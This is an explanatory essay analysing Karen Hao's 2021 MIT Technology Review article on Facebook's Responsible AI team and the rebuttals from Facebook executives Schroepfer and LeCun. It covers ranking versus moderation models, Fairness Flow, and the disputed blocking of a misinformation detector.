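# Facebook's Reply to Karen Hao's 2021 Article on Its Responsible AI Team

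## What Karen Hao's article reported

On March 11, 2021, MIT Technology Review published *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation of Facebook's Responsible AI team by Karen Hao, the magazine's senior AI editor. Facebook had started the team, a central group, in 2018 to examine how its algorithms affect society. Hao (2021) argued that the team worked mainly on AI bias, a model's tendency to treat some groups of users worse than others, and left aside the misinformation and hate speech for which Facebook was most notorious. She attributed that choice to the company's pursuit of growth. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, rejected the article's core narrative, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said it was full of factual errors. The dispute concerned both the facts about the team and the larger question of whether the way Facebook ranks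 posts drives people apart politically.

### The people

Hao trained as a mechanical engineer and worked at a Silicon Valley startup before she became a journalist, according to WiDS Worldwide's *Covering AI and Ethics Washing in the Tech Industry*. Her article focused mainly on Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the Responsible AI team. Quiñonero came to Facebook in 2012 from Microsoft, where his team used machine learning to get more people to click on ads in Bing. He did similar work on ads at Facebook, and within a year his team could build, train and test a new model in one week instead of six to eight. The news feed engineers then adopted the same techniques.

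In 2014 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela became head of Applied Machine Learning, the group that puts AI research into Facebook's products. There he built FBLearner Flow, an internal platform on which engineers with little AI experience could train and launch models within days. By mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it, and they had trained over a million models. Hao was drawn to him partly because he had spread these algorithms through the company before taking charge of making them less harmful.

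Schroepfer asked Quiñonero to start the team. Facebook recruited LeCun in December 2013 to lead FAIR, its fundamental research lab. In Factually's *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), Hao described FAIR as a basic-science group that did no work on the platform itself. The fourth executive in the story is Joel Kaplan, vice president of global public policy, a former deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush and Facebook's highest-ranking Republican. His policy team vetted proposed changes to what users see. It was separate from the Responsible AI team, as Hao explained to Hickey in *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*.

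### How the story came about

In the spring of 2020 Ari Entin, Facebook's AI communications director, emailed Hao to ask if she wanted a deeper look at the company's AI work. She talked to several of its AI leaders and chose to focus on Quiñonero, and Entin agreed. Over nine months she held regular video calls with Quiñonero, which Entin also joined, and interviewed Facebook executives, current and former employees, people elsewhere in the industry and outside experts. Many of these people spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. Facebook also gave her documentation of the team's work and a list of its other "integrity" projects, its term for efforts against misinformation, hate speech and similar harms. It did not grant an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

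Hao wanted to know what Quiñonero's team was doing about lies and hate on the platform. By her account, Entin and Quiñonero dropped or redirected those questions and wanted to discuss only AI bias. She told Factually that it took her about eight months to see that her story was about what the team did not do. In her last conversation with Quiñonero, a month after the Capitol riot of January 2021, she asked why his team had not looked at changing how posts were ranked to limit misinformation and extremism. He answered that this was other teams' job and that his team could not feasibly study everything.

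### Ranking models and moderation models

Much of the later argument turns on a difference between two kinds of software. A ranking model decides which posts or groups a user sees, and in what order. Quiñonero explained the basic design in a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Definitions of Fairness*. When he arrived in 2012, separate models estimated the probability that a user would click on a post, comment on it or share it. Each action had a value, and a formula combined the estimates into one number. In the simplest case the formula is a weighted sum:

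score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight Facebook gives that action. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The sum has no term for whether a post is true, so a false post that draws many comments ranks as high as a true one that draws the same number.

A moderation model instead estimates whether a post breaks Facebook's rules or comes close to breaking them. Some of these models send suspect posts to human reviewers, and others act on posts directly. In a note dated November 15, 2018, Zuckerberg set out a plan to extend these models. Facebook would train AI to recognize "borderline content", posts that stop just short of breaking the rules, and show those posts to fewer people. Facebook (2020) later emailed the text of the note to members of a Dutch working group on misinformation.

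Both kinds of model affect the feed, but a ranking model scores every post, while a moderation model affects only the posts it catches. Hao argued that moderation will always miss some. A model that has learned to detect Holocaust denial cannot immediately detect denial of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. It first needs thousands or even millions of examples of the new material, and users can meanwhile reword their posts to avoid detection. The ranking system still promotes the posts that moderation misses if they attract engagement (likes, comments, shares and visits). On this view, better moderation cannot make up for leaving the ranking models unchanged.

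### How Facebook launched a model

According to the article, both kinds of model went through the same procedure. A team trained a new model on FBLearner Flow, either to change the order of posts or to catch more content that violated the rules. It tested the model on a small subset of users and measured the change in likes, comments, shares and other engagement. If engagement fell too much, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it launched the model and kept monitoring it.

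Hao's named source for the test was Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018. Gade had also written on Twitter that every few days his engineers got alerts that likes or comments were down, and then had to work out why and whether any model needed retraining. Hao wrote that the process was still the same in 2021, but she didn't name a source for this.

In her Factually interview, Hao described a middle case that the article leaves out. Sometimes a model lowers engagement but does very well at reducing misinformation, and people from several parts of the company discuss whether to accept the trade-off. She said they usually decide against it, and the team goes back to look for a model that reduces misinformation just as well without lowering engagement. A model that lowers engagement can therefore still be approved, but whoever proposes it has to persuade the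 others.

### From SAIL to Responsible AI

The team dates from the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when news broke that a political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. Schroepfer asked Quiñonero to examine the social impact of the company's algorithms, a directive that Hao called a little vague. That April, Quiñonero created the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL, with five people. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in models. The group also discussed very different projects, such as using software to identify comments that express extreme views and hide them unless users chose to see them. Members hoped that SAIL would eventually evaluate AI projects across Facebook and stop those that broke its guidelines. Former employees told Hao that SAIL got few resources because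 its work did nothing for growth, and that many of its ideas stayed academic.

Kloumann's tool became Fairness Flow. Its first trial, on the algorithm that matches job seekers with employers, compared the quality of recommendations for men and women, and for people over and under 40. Kloumann then presented the tool at Facebook's developer conference in May 2018, as Quartz reported in *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*.

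On August 29, 2018, President Trump and other Republicans were accusing the big technology companies of suppressing conservative voices, and a Trump tweet was spreading the hashtag #StopTheBias. On September 20, Zuckerberg met with Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL's creation, wanting to know what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from Facebook's moderation models. AI bias became Quiñonero's top priority, and he got more money and a bigger team. In his November note, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had begun "a major effort" on algorithmic fairness that year. In 2020, SAIL merged with a group working on data privacy, and the combined team became Responsible AI.

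Fairness Flow, the team's best-known product, compares a model's accuracy across groups of users. Facebook described the method in *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021). An engineer supplies the model's predictions, the correct answers, and each example's group, such as an age band. The tool then measures how well the model does on each group, including whether it systematically predicts too high or too low. It can also check the people who label training data by comparing their labels with experts' labels.

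Facebook used it during India's 2019 general election on a model that picked out political posts for human reviewers to check. Quiñonero told Gradient Dissent that if the model gives a batch of posts a score of 0.6, about 60 percent of them should need review, whatever the language. If the true share in one language were only 40 percent, reviewers would spend more time on that language than its posts warranted, and too little on the others.

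The tool can find such a gap, but people must decide what would be fair. Its guidelines offer four definitions, and some definitions of fairness contradict each other. As examples, Quiñonero said a model might have to work well enough for everyone, work equally well for everyone, or give extra protection to groups with a history of disadvantage. None of these definitions covers what a ranking model promotes, so a model that predicts clicks equally well for every group would pass an equal-accuracy test even if the posts it promoted were false.

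Teams could also choose not to use Fairness Flow. In the civil rights audit that Facebook released in July 2020, outside auditors found that the tool was a voluntary pilot, not open to all teams, and urged the company to make such checks mandatory. The fairness consultations that the Responsible AI team began offering product teams in December 2019 were also voluntary. According to Facebook, Fairness Flow was still optional at the end of March 2021.

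### The five claims

Hao's case against Facebook comes down to five claims, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

1. Models that maximize engagement favor inflammatory content. The support is mostly documents, one of them at second hand. A 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher, attributed 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups to the company's own recommendation tools. Hao took the figure from the Wall Street Journal, where Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, had published it. She also relied on Zuckerberg's 2018 note, which described engagement rising as posts approach the limit of the rules. Zuckerberg presented this as the way people behave wherever the limit lies; Hao put it down to algorithms that reward such posts. Her other support was a New York University study of partisan publishers'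 pages and an anonymous former AI researcher, who said that internal studies had linked these models to polarization.

2. Leaders weakened or halted fixes that would have cost growth. Earlier press reports carry most of the weight. Horwitz and Seetharaman, drawing on internal documents and largely unnamed people, described a task force that in 2018 called some of its own proposals against polarization "antigrowth" and later disbanded. They also described a plan to reduce the influence of hyperactive users, which Zuckerberg approved only after cutting its weighting by 80 percent. Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team had championed the plan, confirmed on the record that he had argued for it. To this Hao added reports from the Washington Post and the New York Times, and new anonymous testimony, including a former researcher's account of Kaplan's team blocking a detector of medical misinformation as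 unfair to conservatives. Facebook disputed the pattern. The link to growth is direct in the task force's case, since its members warned of lower engagement. In the disputes over conservatives it runs through politics: angering them, Hao argued, could lose Facebook users and invite regulation from a Republican government.

3. Leaders steered the Responsible AI team toward AI bias, above all after the meeting of September 2018. Here Hao had a named insider. Rachad Alao, the team's engineering director, told her that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding this work, though Alao joined only in April 2019. A former leader in Facebook's AI organization, speaking anonymously, described the early brainstorming. The article names no source for what Zuckerberg said at the meeting.

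4. The motive was to avoid regulation and protect growth. This is Hao's inference, and Facebook denied it in the article. She drew it from the timing of the meeting, from Schroepfer's prediction that Congress would soon legislate against algorithmic discrimination, and from what employees told her about pay and promotion. A federal lawsuit accusing Facebook of discrimination in housing ads followed a few months after the meeting. She told Factually that the company had never confirmed that anti-conservative bias came up between Zuckerberg and Quiñonero, and that the timing persuaded her. To Hickey she introduced the same point with the words "my understanding is".

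5. No team at Facebook had a mandate to change the ranking models so as to limit misinformation. Hao said she confirmed this after Entin and another spokesperson gave her what she called a full list of the company's integrity initiatives. The claim concerns ranking, so the existence of teams that build moderation models does not contradict it. An unnamed spokesperson replied that the work was spread among teams with expertise in their own parts of the platform. Hao set against this an on-the-record interview with Schroepfer, who had told her that when an area is important and ill-defined, Facebook creates a dedicated team for it.

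## What Facebook's executives said after publication

Facebook released a research paper on AI fairness on March 11, 2021, the day the article appeared, and LeCun announced the research on Twitter. Readers asked Hao whether Facebook had published the paper in response to her. In a post that The Next Web (2021) reproduced, she said no. She wrote that Facebook had wanted the paper in her story, had given her an early draft, and had timed the release so that the paper and story would complement each other, because it expected her to include the paper. If her account of Facebook's intentions is right, the company still expected some coverage of its bias research when it set the date.

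### The fairness paper

The paper was very probably *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021). It dates from the same month, and its 16 authors include Quiñonero and Kloumann. This identification is based only on date and subject. Hao's post gives no title, and The Next Web credited the research to FAIR, LeCun's lab.

Bakalar and colleagues separate what a system ought to do from whether it does it. They start from the two mistakes that a yes-or-no decision can produce. In a system that removes bullying, a false positive takes down an innocent post, and a false negative leaves a bullying post up. Suppose people decide that a false negative is c times as bad as a false positive. The total cost of using a cut-off t is then

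cost(t) = FP(t) + c × FN(t)

where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The cost is lowest when the system acts on every case with a probability above 1/(1 + c). A doctor who thinks an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy should therefore treat every patient whose chance of cancer exceeds 20 percent. For a spam filter, the company might decide that removing a good post is ten times as bad as showing spam. Then c is 0.1 and the cut-off rises to 91 percent.

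The formula doesn't include how common cancer or spam is in a group. If mistakes are equally harmful in two groups, the same cut-off should apply to both, even though the results will differ. In the paper's invented cancer example, 26 percent of the women and 22 percent of the men have the disease. The shared cut-off leaves 22 percent of the women's cancers and 43 percent of the men's untreated. Bakalar and colleagues accept that gap because equalizing the rates would make at least one group worse off.

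This principle applies to the blocked detector of medical misinformation in Hao's article. If conservatives post more misinformation than liberals, an equal cut-off will catch more conservative posts, and by the paper's reasoning that is fair unless the company openly decides that mistakes about one side's posts are more serious. Hao told Hickey that the Responsible AI team's teaching materials made the same point with a case about misinformation and political bias. By her account, Kaplan's policy team took fairness to mean that a model must affect both sides equally, an interpretation the researchers' definition did not support.

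The paper is less useful for answering Hao's main complaint. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish fairness in a product's goals, in the rules that apply within it, and in how software and human reviewers carry out those rules. Their measurements concern the third level. They write that unfairness in a product's goals may force its leaders to rethink those goals and move significant resources. Ranking posts by engagement is one such goal. Measuring error rates cannot settle whether it is a good one, because someone has to decide which harms count before measuring them.

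### Schroepfer's statement

Schroepfer also replied on Twitter, and a Facebook spokesperson pointed to a statement by him as the company's official response. VentureBeat reported in its weekly AI newsletter that he called the article's core narrative incorrect. In the reporter's judgment, Schroepfer's statement made no effort to dispute the article's facts.

Hao's recollection matches it. She told Factually in April 2021 that Schroepfer, in his first reply to her, said he feared the article would convince people AI bias was not an issue and deter them from working on it. Another Twitter user found it odd that he answered a charge of hiding behind bias work by pointing to that work. In the Factually interview, Hao called algorithmic discrimination a very real problem at Facebook, citing the government's allegation that its ad system showed houses for sale to white users and houses for rent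 to Black users. But she objected that Facebook could work on both bias and misinformation and had chosen the one that did not threaten growth.

She also took the reply as confirmation of her reporting, because former employees had told her that Facebook's executives engage with criticism only when they feel threatened, and because Schroepfer had said nothing that undermined the article. Neither point proves much, since an executive has good reason to answer a damaging article whether it is right or wrong. Schroepfer objected to the narrative, which depends on a motive that Hao had inferred. He could accept every meeting and document she described and still deny that the fear of regulation explained them. To be persuasive, he would have needed to offer another explanation for the team's turn to AI bias in the autumn of 2018, and neither VentureBeat nor Hao reports one from him.

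Schroepfer later gave an interview to the journalist Casey Newton, probably for Platformer's *Facebook's AI reckoning*. As Hao paraphrased the interview to Factually, he was upset that the article had attacked this team, of all the teams at Facebook. She called that a complete mischaracterization, because she had described people who were trying to do the right thing but whose hands were tied. The article's text supports her, but its subheading was harsher. It introduced Quiñonero as "the man who built them", meaning the algorithms behind Facebook's "insatiable habit for lies and hate speech", and added that he couldn't fix the problem. A colleague could easily read that as an attack on him.

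### LeCun's posts

LeCun, unlike Schroepfer, said the article's facts were wrong. The Next Web embedded several of his posts, which are dated March 12, although its writer places the argument on Thursday, March 11. Time zones may explain the difference.

LeCun opened one post with "No it doesn't", replying to a statement that The Next Web did not quote. He wrote that one can apparently cover AI fairness "without paying attention to journalistic fairness", and that this was a case of knowing the reality, reading an article about it and thinking "WTF?" In a reply to Hao, he wrote that her piece had surprised him and many of his colleagues. He considered it "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent", and ended by asking what had happened to her. In another post, he blamed cable news and talk radio for polarization in America.

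None of these posts identifies a particular error. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, an item in The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a little more detail. By its account, LeCun objected to Hao's description of the ranking system, of the part Quiñonero had played and of the way his group worked. The item does not quote LeCun, and it is imprecise elsewhere, crediting the Responsible AI team with building disinformation-reducing models that Hao had attributed to other parts of the company. Still, it suggests that LeCun objected to her account of ranking as well as to her tone. VentureBeat reported that Hao and her editor reviewed his claims of inaccuracy and found no factual error.

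The complaint about ill intent is partly right, because Hao did attribute a self-interested motive to Facebook's leaders, which the company denied. But she explained most employees' behavior by their incentives, which could lead them to cause harm without wanting to. She told Factually that they weren't evil, that their pay and promotion depended on engagement or other business metrics, and that each worked on a small part of a very large company.

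Some of the hostility in the exchange came from the press coverage. In an openly hostile commentary, The Next Web's writer called LeCun's posts a "tirade", compared Facebook to a leaking nuclear plant and congratulated Hao. He also described the posts as an admission that Facebook was beyond anyone's control, though LeCun did not write that. VentureBeat introduced LeCun by recalling his public quarrel with Timnit Gebru over AI bias the previous summer, when she co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gideon Lichfield, one of Hao's editors, posted a thread about the response from Facebook's public relations staff, and Daring Fireball's *Facebook’s Playbook for Responding to Polarization Accusations* (2021) directed readers to the thread.

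### LeCun on Myanmar

LeCun's most detailed defense concerned Myanmar, where hate speech on Facebook had helped inflame violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Next Web printed this thread with cuts, so parts of it may be missing. LeCun wrote that when Myanmar's government began to spread hateful disinformation about the Rohingya, Facebook took down the government's fake accounts and hired moderators who spoke Burmese. The moderators could not keep up with the number of posts, he said, so Facebook set out to automate as much of the work as possible. It built what he called the world's best Burmese-English translation system, which let English-speaking moderators help. It also developed software to detect hateful and violent speech in Burmese, but had little data to train it on. LeCun said that Facebook had therefore spent the previous two years building multilingual systems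 that could detect hate speech in any language without much training data.

LeCun said Facebook took these measures quickly once the problem became clear, but conceded that it was "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things from happening". He connected the delay with the United Nations' reports on Myanmar. His concession matches Facebook's 2018 admission, which Hao reported, that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. LeCun added that such measures are not instantaneous, easy or cheap. That may explain the delay, but he and Hao agreed that it had happened.

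His point about training data partly answers Hao's argument that moderation models need many examples of each new kind of material. A multilingual model needs fewer examples when the material is familiar and only the language is new, because what it learns from English can carry over to Burmese. It helps less when the subject is also new, as in her example of Rohingya genocide denial. Hao also told Factually that AI moderation would never work without a nuanced understanding of language, including sarcasm and references to history, and she thought that understanding was decades away. Her judgment was based on the technology of 2021 and becomes weaker as language models improve.

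The measures LeCun listed all concern moderation, and nothing in the thread as printed addresses Hao's separate complaint about ranking. She argued that Facebook's recommendation systems would spread significantly less hate and misinformation if they were designed to maximize something other than engagement, though she did not estimate how much less. She also doubted that Facebook could survive such a change at its present size, so the remedy she had in mind was far more drastic than better moderation.

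Facebook had an outside party assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, but the assessment left open whether ranking had made matters worse there. Researchers at Harvard's Carr Center later reviewed it and concluded that it largely omitted the Rohingya and failed to examine whether algorithms had played a role, according to VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*. Neither LeCun nor Hao could therefore have used the assessment as evidence of whether the ranking models were at fault.

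*Social Engagement vs. Social Good* cited a statistic in Facebook's favor that has a similar gap. Facebook reported that AI had flagged around 95 percent of the hate speech the company removed between July and September 2020. If Facebook removed 1,000 hateful posts, software had flagged about 950 of them. The percentage would be the same whether users had written 1,100 such posts or 10,000, so it is little help in estimating how much hate speech stayed up. The statistic does support the paper's criticism that Hao made little mention of Facebook's work on removing hate speech, detecting hateful memes and limiting divisive content.

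Quiñonero had made a similar argument to LeCun's before publication. Near the end of an hour-long interview, he told Hao that AI was often unfairly painted as "the culprit", and that people would spread lies and hate speech on Facebook whether or not the company used AI. That is surely true of some lies and hate speech, but Hao was asking how many more people see such posts because a model promotes them.

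### The Fairness Flow post

At the end of March, Facebook published a description of Fairness Flow. VentureBeat presented the post as pushback against Hao's judgment that the Responsible AI team was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, extremism and polarization. The post reported on the tool's use at Instagram, where a team was attaching "model cards", short documents that include a bias assessment, to its models. The practice could cover all of Instagram's models by the end of 2022. But Fairness Flow worked only on certain kinds of model, chiefly those that learn from large amounts of labeled data.

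Two outside researchers told VentureBeat that this was not enough. Mike Cook, of Queen Mary University of London, argued that Fairness Flow compares a model's output with what its engineers expect, so it cannot correct bad data or bad aims. As he understood Facebook's standard, an advertising model that shows technology jobs mostly to men because mostly men click on them could pass, since the tool measures the model against those clicks. Os Keyes, of the University of Washington, called the tool a very standard process. Keyes said that if the company meant the post as an answer to recent criticism, it read more like an effort to pretend the criticism had never happened.

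## Whether the article was accurate and fair about the team

MIT Technology Review corrected Hao's article, though on smaller points than LeCun's complaint would suggest. A copy in the records of the House of Representatives, printed on March 25, 2021, ends with two notes. In one, the magazine amended a line that wrongly suggested Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, had used Fairness Flow, the Responsible AI team's tool for measuring bias. In the other, it clarified when Rachad Alao, the team's engineering director, had joined the company. The notes are undated, but the magazine made both changes within two weeks of publication, before this copy was printed.

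VentureBeat reported that Hao and her editor had found no factual error, but the original article did contain one, the Kaplan mistake. VentureBeat's newsletter came out in the same week as the article, so the magazine may have found the mistake later, or it may have regarded it as loose wording. The magazine was also judging its own work, and VentureBeat did not mention checking LeCun's complaints independently. The newsletter wrongly stated that Facebook had no system for testing algorithms for bias, when Hao had described one that teams were free to ignore.

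The Kaplan correction helps the Responsible AI team more than it helps Kaplan's, because the original line tied the Responsible AI team's tool to the blocking of misinformation models. Without that line, the article has no example of anyone using Fairness Flow to protect misinformation. Hao warned only that this could happen if engineers adopted the idea of fairness that Kaplan's staff preferred. The magazine stood by its charge against the staff, and its correction note repeated that they had asked for models to be retrained in ways that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines.

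The note on Alao's start date shows that he did not witness Zuckerberg's September 2018 meeting with Quiñonero, although Hao quoted him right after describing it.

LeCun also objected to how Quiñonero's role was portrayed, and he had a better case against the headlines than against the article itself. Hao credited Quiñonero with some of the first targeting algorithms and with a platform that other engineers used to train their own models. The summary that circulated on social media, preserved in a forum post titled *He got Facebook hooked on AI*, was blunter. It said that Facebook had begun building "responsible AI" three years earlier and added, "This is the story of how it failed." The Batch then called Quiñonero the architect of Facebook's recommendation algorithms, which is more than Hao had claimed.

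Hao printed Facebook's replies beside several of her most damaging charges. A former AI researcher told her that users drawn to melancholy posts could end up seeing increasingly negative material, and that his team had proposed changing the ranking models for those users. A Facebook spokesperson said she could not find documentation of the proposal. The same researcher dismissed a project to predict suicides during live videos as "more of a PR stunt". Facebook answered that the project's team had since succeeded in predicting which users were at risk and had increased the number of wellness checks. Hao noted that the company released no data on the accuracy of these predictions. The article presents both sides of each dispute but not enough evidence to settle either.

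### The blocked misinformation detector

The most serious episode in the article concerns Kaplan's staff. After Republicans began complaining of anti-conservative bias in 2016, his team started to review by hand how misinformation-detection models affected different users. Facebook attaches about 200 "traits" to each profile, including political leanings. Users supply some of these traits, and models estimate others. According to a former researcher whose work went through these reviews, the staff used the traits to assemble groups of users with largely conservative interests, then ran special analyses of how moderation decisions would affect those users' posts.

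The researcher said that they once blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation, even though it had clearly cut the number of people whom anti-vaccine campaigns reached. They told its developers that it could not launch until it stopped affecting conservatives more than liberals. The Responsible AI team later gave the opposite guidance, that a fair model should flag more posts from whichever side posts more misinformation, "as judged by public consensus".

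In an invented example, two groups of users post 1,000 items each, with 100 false posts in the first group and 50 in the second. A detector catches 80 percent of the false posts in each group and, for simplicity, never flags a true one. It therefore flags 80 posts from the first group and 40 from the second.

This result is fair under the team's guidance, because a false post is equally likely to be caught whoever wrote it, but unfair under the rule that Kaplan's staff reportedly applied, because the first group loses twice as many posts. To flag 40 posts from each group, engineers would have to cut the first group's catch rate from 80 to 40 percent, and the detector would miss 70 of the 150 false posts instead of 30. Raising the second group's number to 80 would also be unfair, because that group has only 50 false posts and at least 30 of the flagged posts would be true.

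The researcher told Hao that a model altered in this way would have "literally no impact on the actual problem". In the example it would still catch 80 false posts, so he would be right only if misinformation were split much more unevenly between the groups. If the second group posted 5 false items instead of 50, the detector would flag 4 of them, and it could then flag only 4 of the first group's 100 to keep the numbers equal. Hao did not report the real proportions.

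Kaplan's staff had a legitimate reason to look for gaps. A detector might flag more conservative posts because it mistakes true posts for false ones, or because the people who labeled its training data shared a political bias. "Public consensus" is also a loose standard for deciding what is false. A gap is therefore a good reason to compare error rates in the two groups, but it doesn't prove bias on its own. The researcher did not describe Kaplan's staff comparing error rates before they demanded equal effects.

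A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that this was a pattern of behavior. He called the cases reported by the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times "individual instances" that he believed the newspapers had mischaracterized. He declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models, so Facebook neither confirmed nor denied the central part of the story. The vaccine case depends on the account of one anonymous former employee. Hao later told Factually that there were "many, many, many examples", and that the team building these models had trouble keeping people because its work so often went unused. She also told Hickey that the blocked detector dated from before the pandemic and that Facebook could have quickly adapted it to false claims about COVID vaccines.

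Many of these incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so Kaplan's staff were not always defying existing guidance. Facebook also did not enforce the guidance after the team wrote it. Still, the episode weakens Hao's judgment that the team's work was essentially irrelevant to misinformation, because the guidance rebutted the argument used to stop a working detector. If the guidance had been binding, Kaplan's staff could not have blocked a model simply for catching more false posts from one side, but the team lacked the authority to make it so.

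### Whose job was misinformation?

Facebook argued that many expert teams shared the work on responsibility. Hao had evidence against this in Schroepfer's remark that central teams were "best practice" and in the company's own list of integrity projects.

Schroepfer's full answer supports Facebook's position a little more than the short version does. He said that as an area matures, product teams take on more of the work. Facebook could argue that misinformation had reached that stage while AI bias was still new. But he also said that "the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest methods, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Facebook does not operate through a single team.

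The list is good evidence because a company facing criticism has every reason to include anything that might help it. But Hao did not publish the list with the article, and her claim depends partly on what counts as changing a ranking model. When Facebook detects a borderline post and pushes it down the feed, it changes what people see. An employee could honestly call this work on ranking and misinformation, though Hao could fairly reply that the system still optimizes for engagement with everything Facebook fails to detect. Her claim is strongest if it means that no team had a mandate to change that goal.

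In his newsletter, Platformer, Casey Newton asked the more basic question, "What should a Responsible AI team be responsible for?" Hao told Factually that an average person would expect a team with that name to be working on misinformation, but that Facebook had "never actually really said" this team was doing so. In her view, the company spoke vaguely about its AI teams and let the public make assumptions. That may be misleading, but the team could hardly break a promise to work on misinformation if nobody had made one on its behalf.

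Some retellings lost this distinction. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a 2022 item in The Batch, said that Quiñonero took charge of the team to reduce the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech. Hao herself went further than her article in a conference interview later in 2021, Marketing AI Institute's *Senior AI Editor Talks Responsible AI*, where she said that Facebook had confirmed its algorithms' polarizing effects and then asked the Responsible AI team "to pivot" to subjects such as fairness. That suggests the team had to abandon an existing program on polarization, but the article describes only a group of five that was still discussing ideas.

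A good argument still supports the test. Schroepfer had asked Quiñonero to examine the social impact of Facebook's algorithms, and by Hao's account Quiñonero had leeway to choose his subjects. Hao showed the team's documentation to Rumman Chowdhury, whose startup Parity advised companies on responsible AI. Chowdhury was surprised that the team would discuss inclusivity and fairness but "not talk about the very real issues happening today". Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the nonprofit Ranking Digital Rights, objected that a company can make up its own terms and then follow them. She asked whether recommending extremist groups would become fair if everyone got the recommendation.

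Chowdhury and Biddle were criticizing the choice of what the team worked on, which Facebook's leaders largely controlled. Misinformation is a fair test of that choice but a poor test of the team's members, because their assignment was narrower. When Hao asked Quiñonero whether the team might take on ranking later, he agreed only vaguely that it would be part of such conversations.

### The argument over motive

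Facebook denied that it had worked on AI bias to protect growth or in anticipation of regulation. A spokesperson said the company had built the team because it was "the right thing to do". That explains why Facebook founded the team in April 2018, but Hao's charge was mostly about the turn to AI bias that September.

Facebook could have made a stronger case by citing the order of events. Kloumann presented her bias tool publicly months before Trump's #StopTheBias tweet. Researchers elsewhere were already paying more attention to bias, partly because of a study of software that rated Black defendants more likely to be rearrested than white defendants arrested for the same or worse offenses. Quiñonero had been reading this research and talking to civil rights experts. Political pressure therefore cannot be the reason the team worked on bias at all, though it might explain Zuckerberg's sudden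 interest.

In the article, Zuckerberg met with Quiñonero three weeks after the tweet. Hao shortened the gap to about a week when she told the story to Factually and to Hickey, which makes the connection sound closer than her own dates allow. A gap of three weeks still suggests a connection, especially since Zuckerberg had not met with Quiñonero in the roughly five months since the lab was created. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good* pointed out that Facebook publicly supported regulation of social media, including rules to limit disinformation. This counts only slightly against Hao, because a company can support regulation in general and still fear a particular law.

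Hao's interviews also complicate the article's claim that everything at Facebook came from "a single motivation", Zuckerberg's desire for growth. She told Factually that people had described him to her as very libertarian, and more afraid of making Facebook an arbiter of truth than of leaving misinformation up. That view may have pushed him in the same direction as growth did, but it is a separate reason, since he could hold it even if removing false posts did the company no harm.

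Hao's account of the staff is more generous than Schroepfer's complaint implied. She said that some team members saw the leaders' interest in anti-conservative bias as a chance to get tools that would also reduce racial and gender bias, and decided to "hitch on to the ride". In the article she quoted Zoubin Ghahramani, a friend of Quiñonero's who helped lead Google Brain, saying that Quiñonero cared deeply about the effects of technology. VentureBeat summed up her view as well-intentioned people in a rotten system that acts to protect itself. So many people may have done the work because it was "the right thing to do". Politics probably explains why their leaders expanded it when they did, though only someone in the meeting could confirm that.

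### How outsiders judged the exchange

Most of the journalists who commented took Hao's side. The Next Web praised her "excellent reporting", and Gruber (2021), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the piece "staggeringly well-reported". The Verge called it "brilliant" in a short recommendation, which the website TechYes copied. None of the three mentioned checking Hao's sources. The Verge's headline also blurred her point that fighting misinformation had never been this team's main task.

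VentureBeat grouped the article's account of Facebook with Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team, as cases of companies suppressing or co-opting their own ethics researchers. It also cited a report by BuzzFeed's Ryan Mac that an employee at an internal Facebook meeting, held the day the article appeared, asked how the company's funding of AI research differed from the tobacco industry's funding of health studies. The reply was that Facebook was not funding its own research in that specific instance.

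Hao also compared the team with Google's in her conference interview. She said Google's team could examine any AI technology the company deployed, and that its leaders lost their jobs after criticizing the language models behind its search engine. An important difference is that the Responsible AI team's narrower remit kept it away from Facebook's most profitable systems.

Gideon Lichfield wrote his thread about Facebook's public relations as a participant, since he had edited the article. Hao told Factually that other journalists had contacted her to say that Facebook had also given them plenty of access and was then extremely displeased when they didn't write the story it wanted. If so, the company's anger was fairly routine and is weak evidence that this article was wrong.

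The Batch gave Facebook's objections more space than most coverage did, but it still accepted much of Hao's conclusion. It urged business leaders to give teams like Responsible AI the authority to set technical priorities and limits.

Hunter Walk, who had led YouTube's consumer product team, offered the most useful disagreement in *Why Facebook's Responsible A.I. Team Needs to Be Able to Lose Money*, a response to Newton's article. He did not believe that social platforms were deliberately trading public anger for profit, but he feared that companies would forbid a responsibility team from making changes that hurt business metrics. He had done something similar at YouTube. When Google asked YouTube to increase its revenue, he took people off the project to improve the site's notoriously abusive comments, because comments weren't tied to a leading business measure. The work stopped even though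 he wanted the comments to improve and nobody intended harm.

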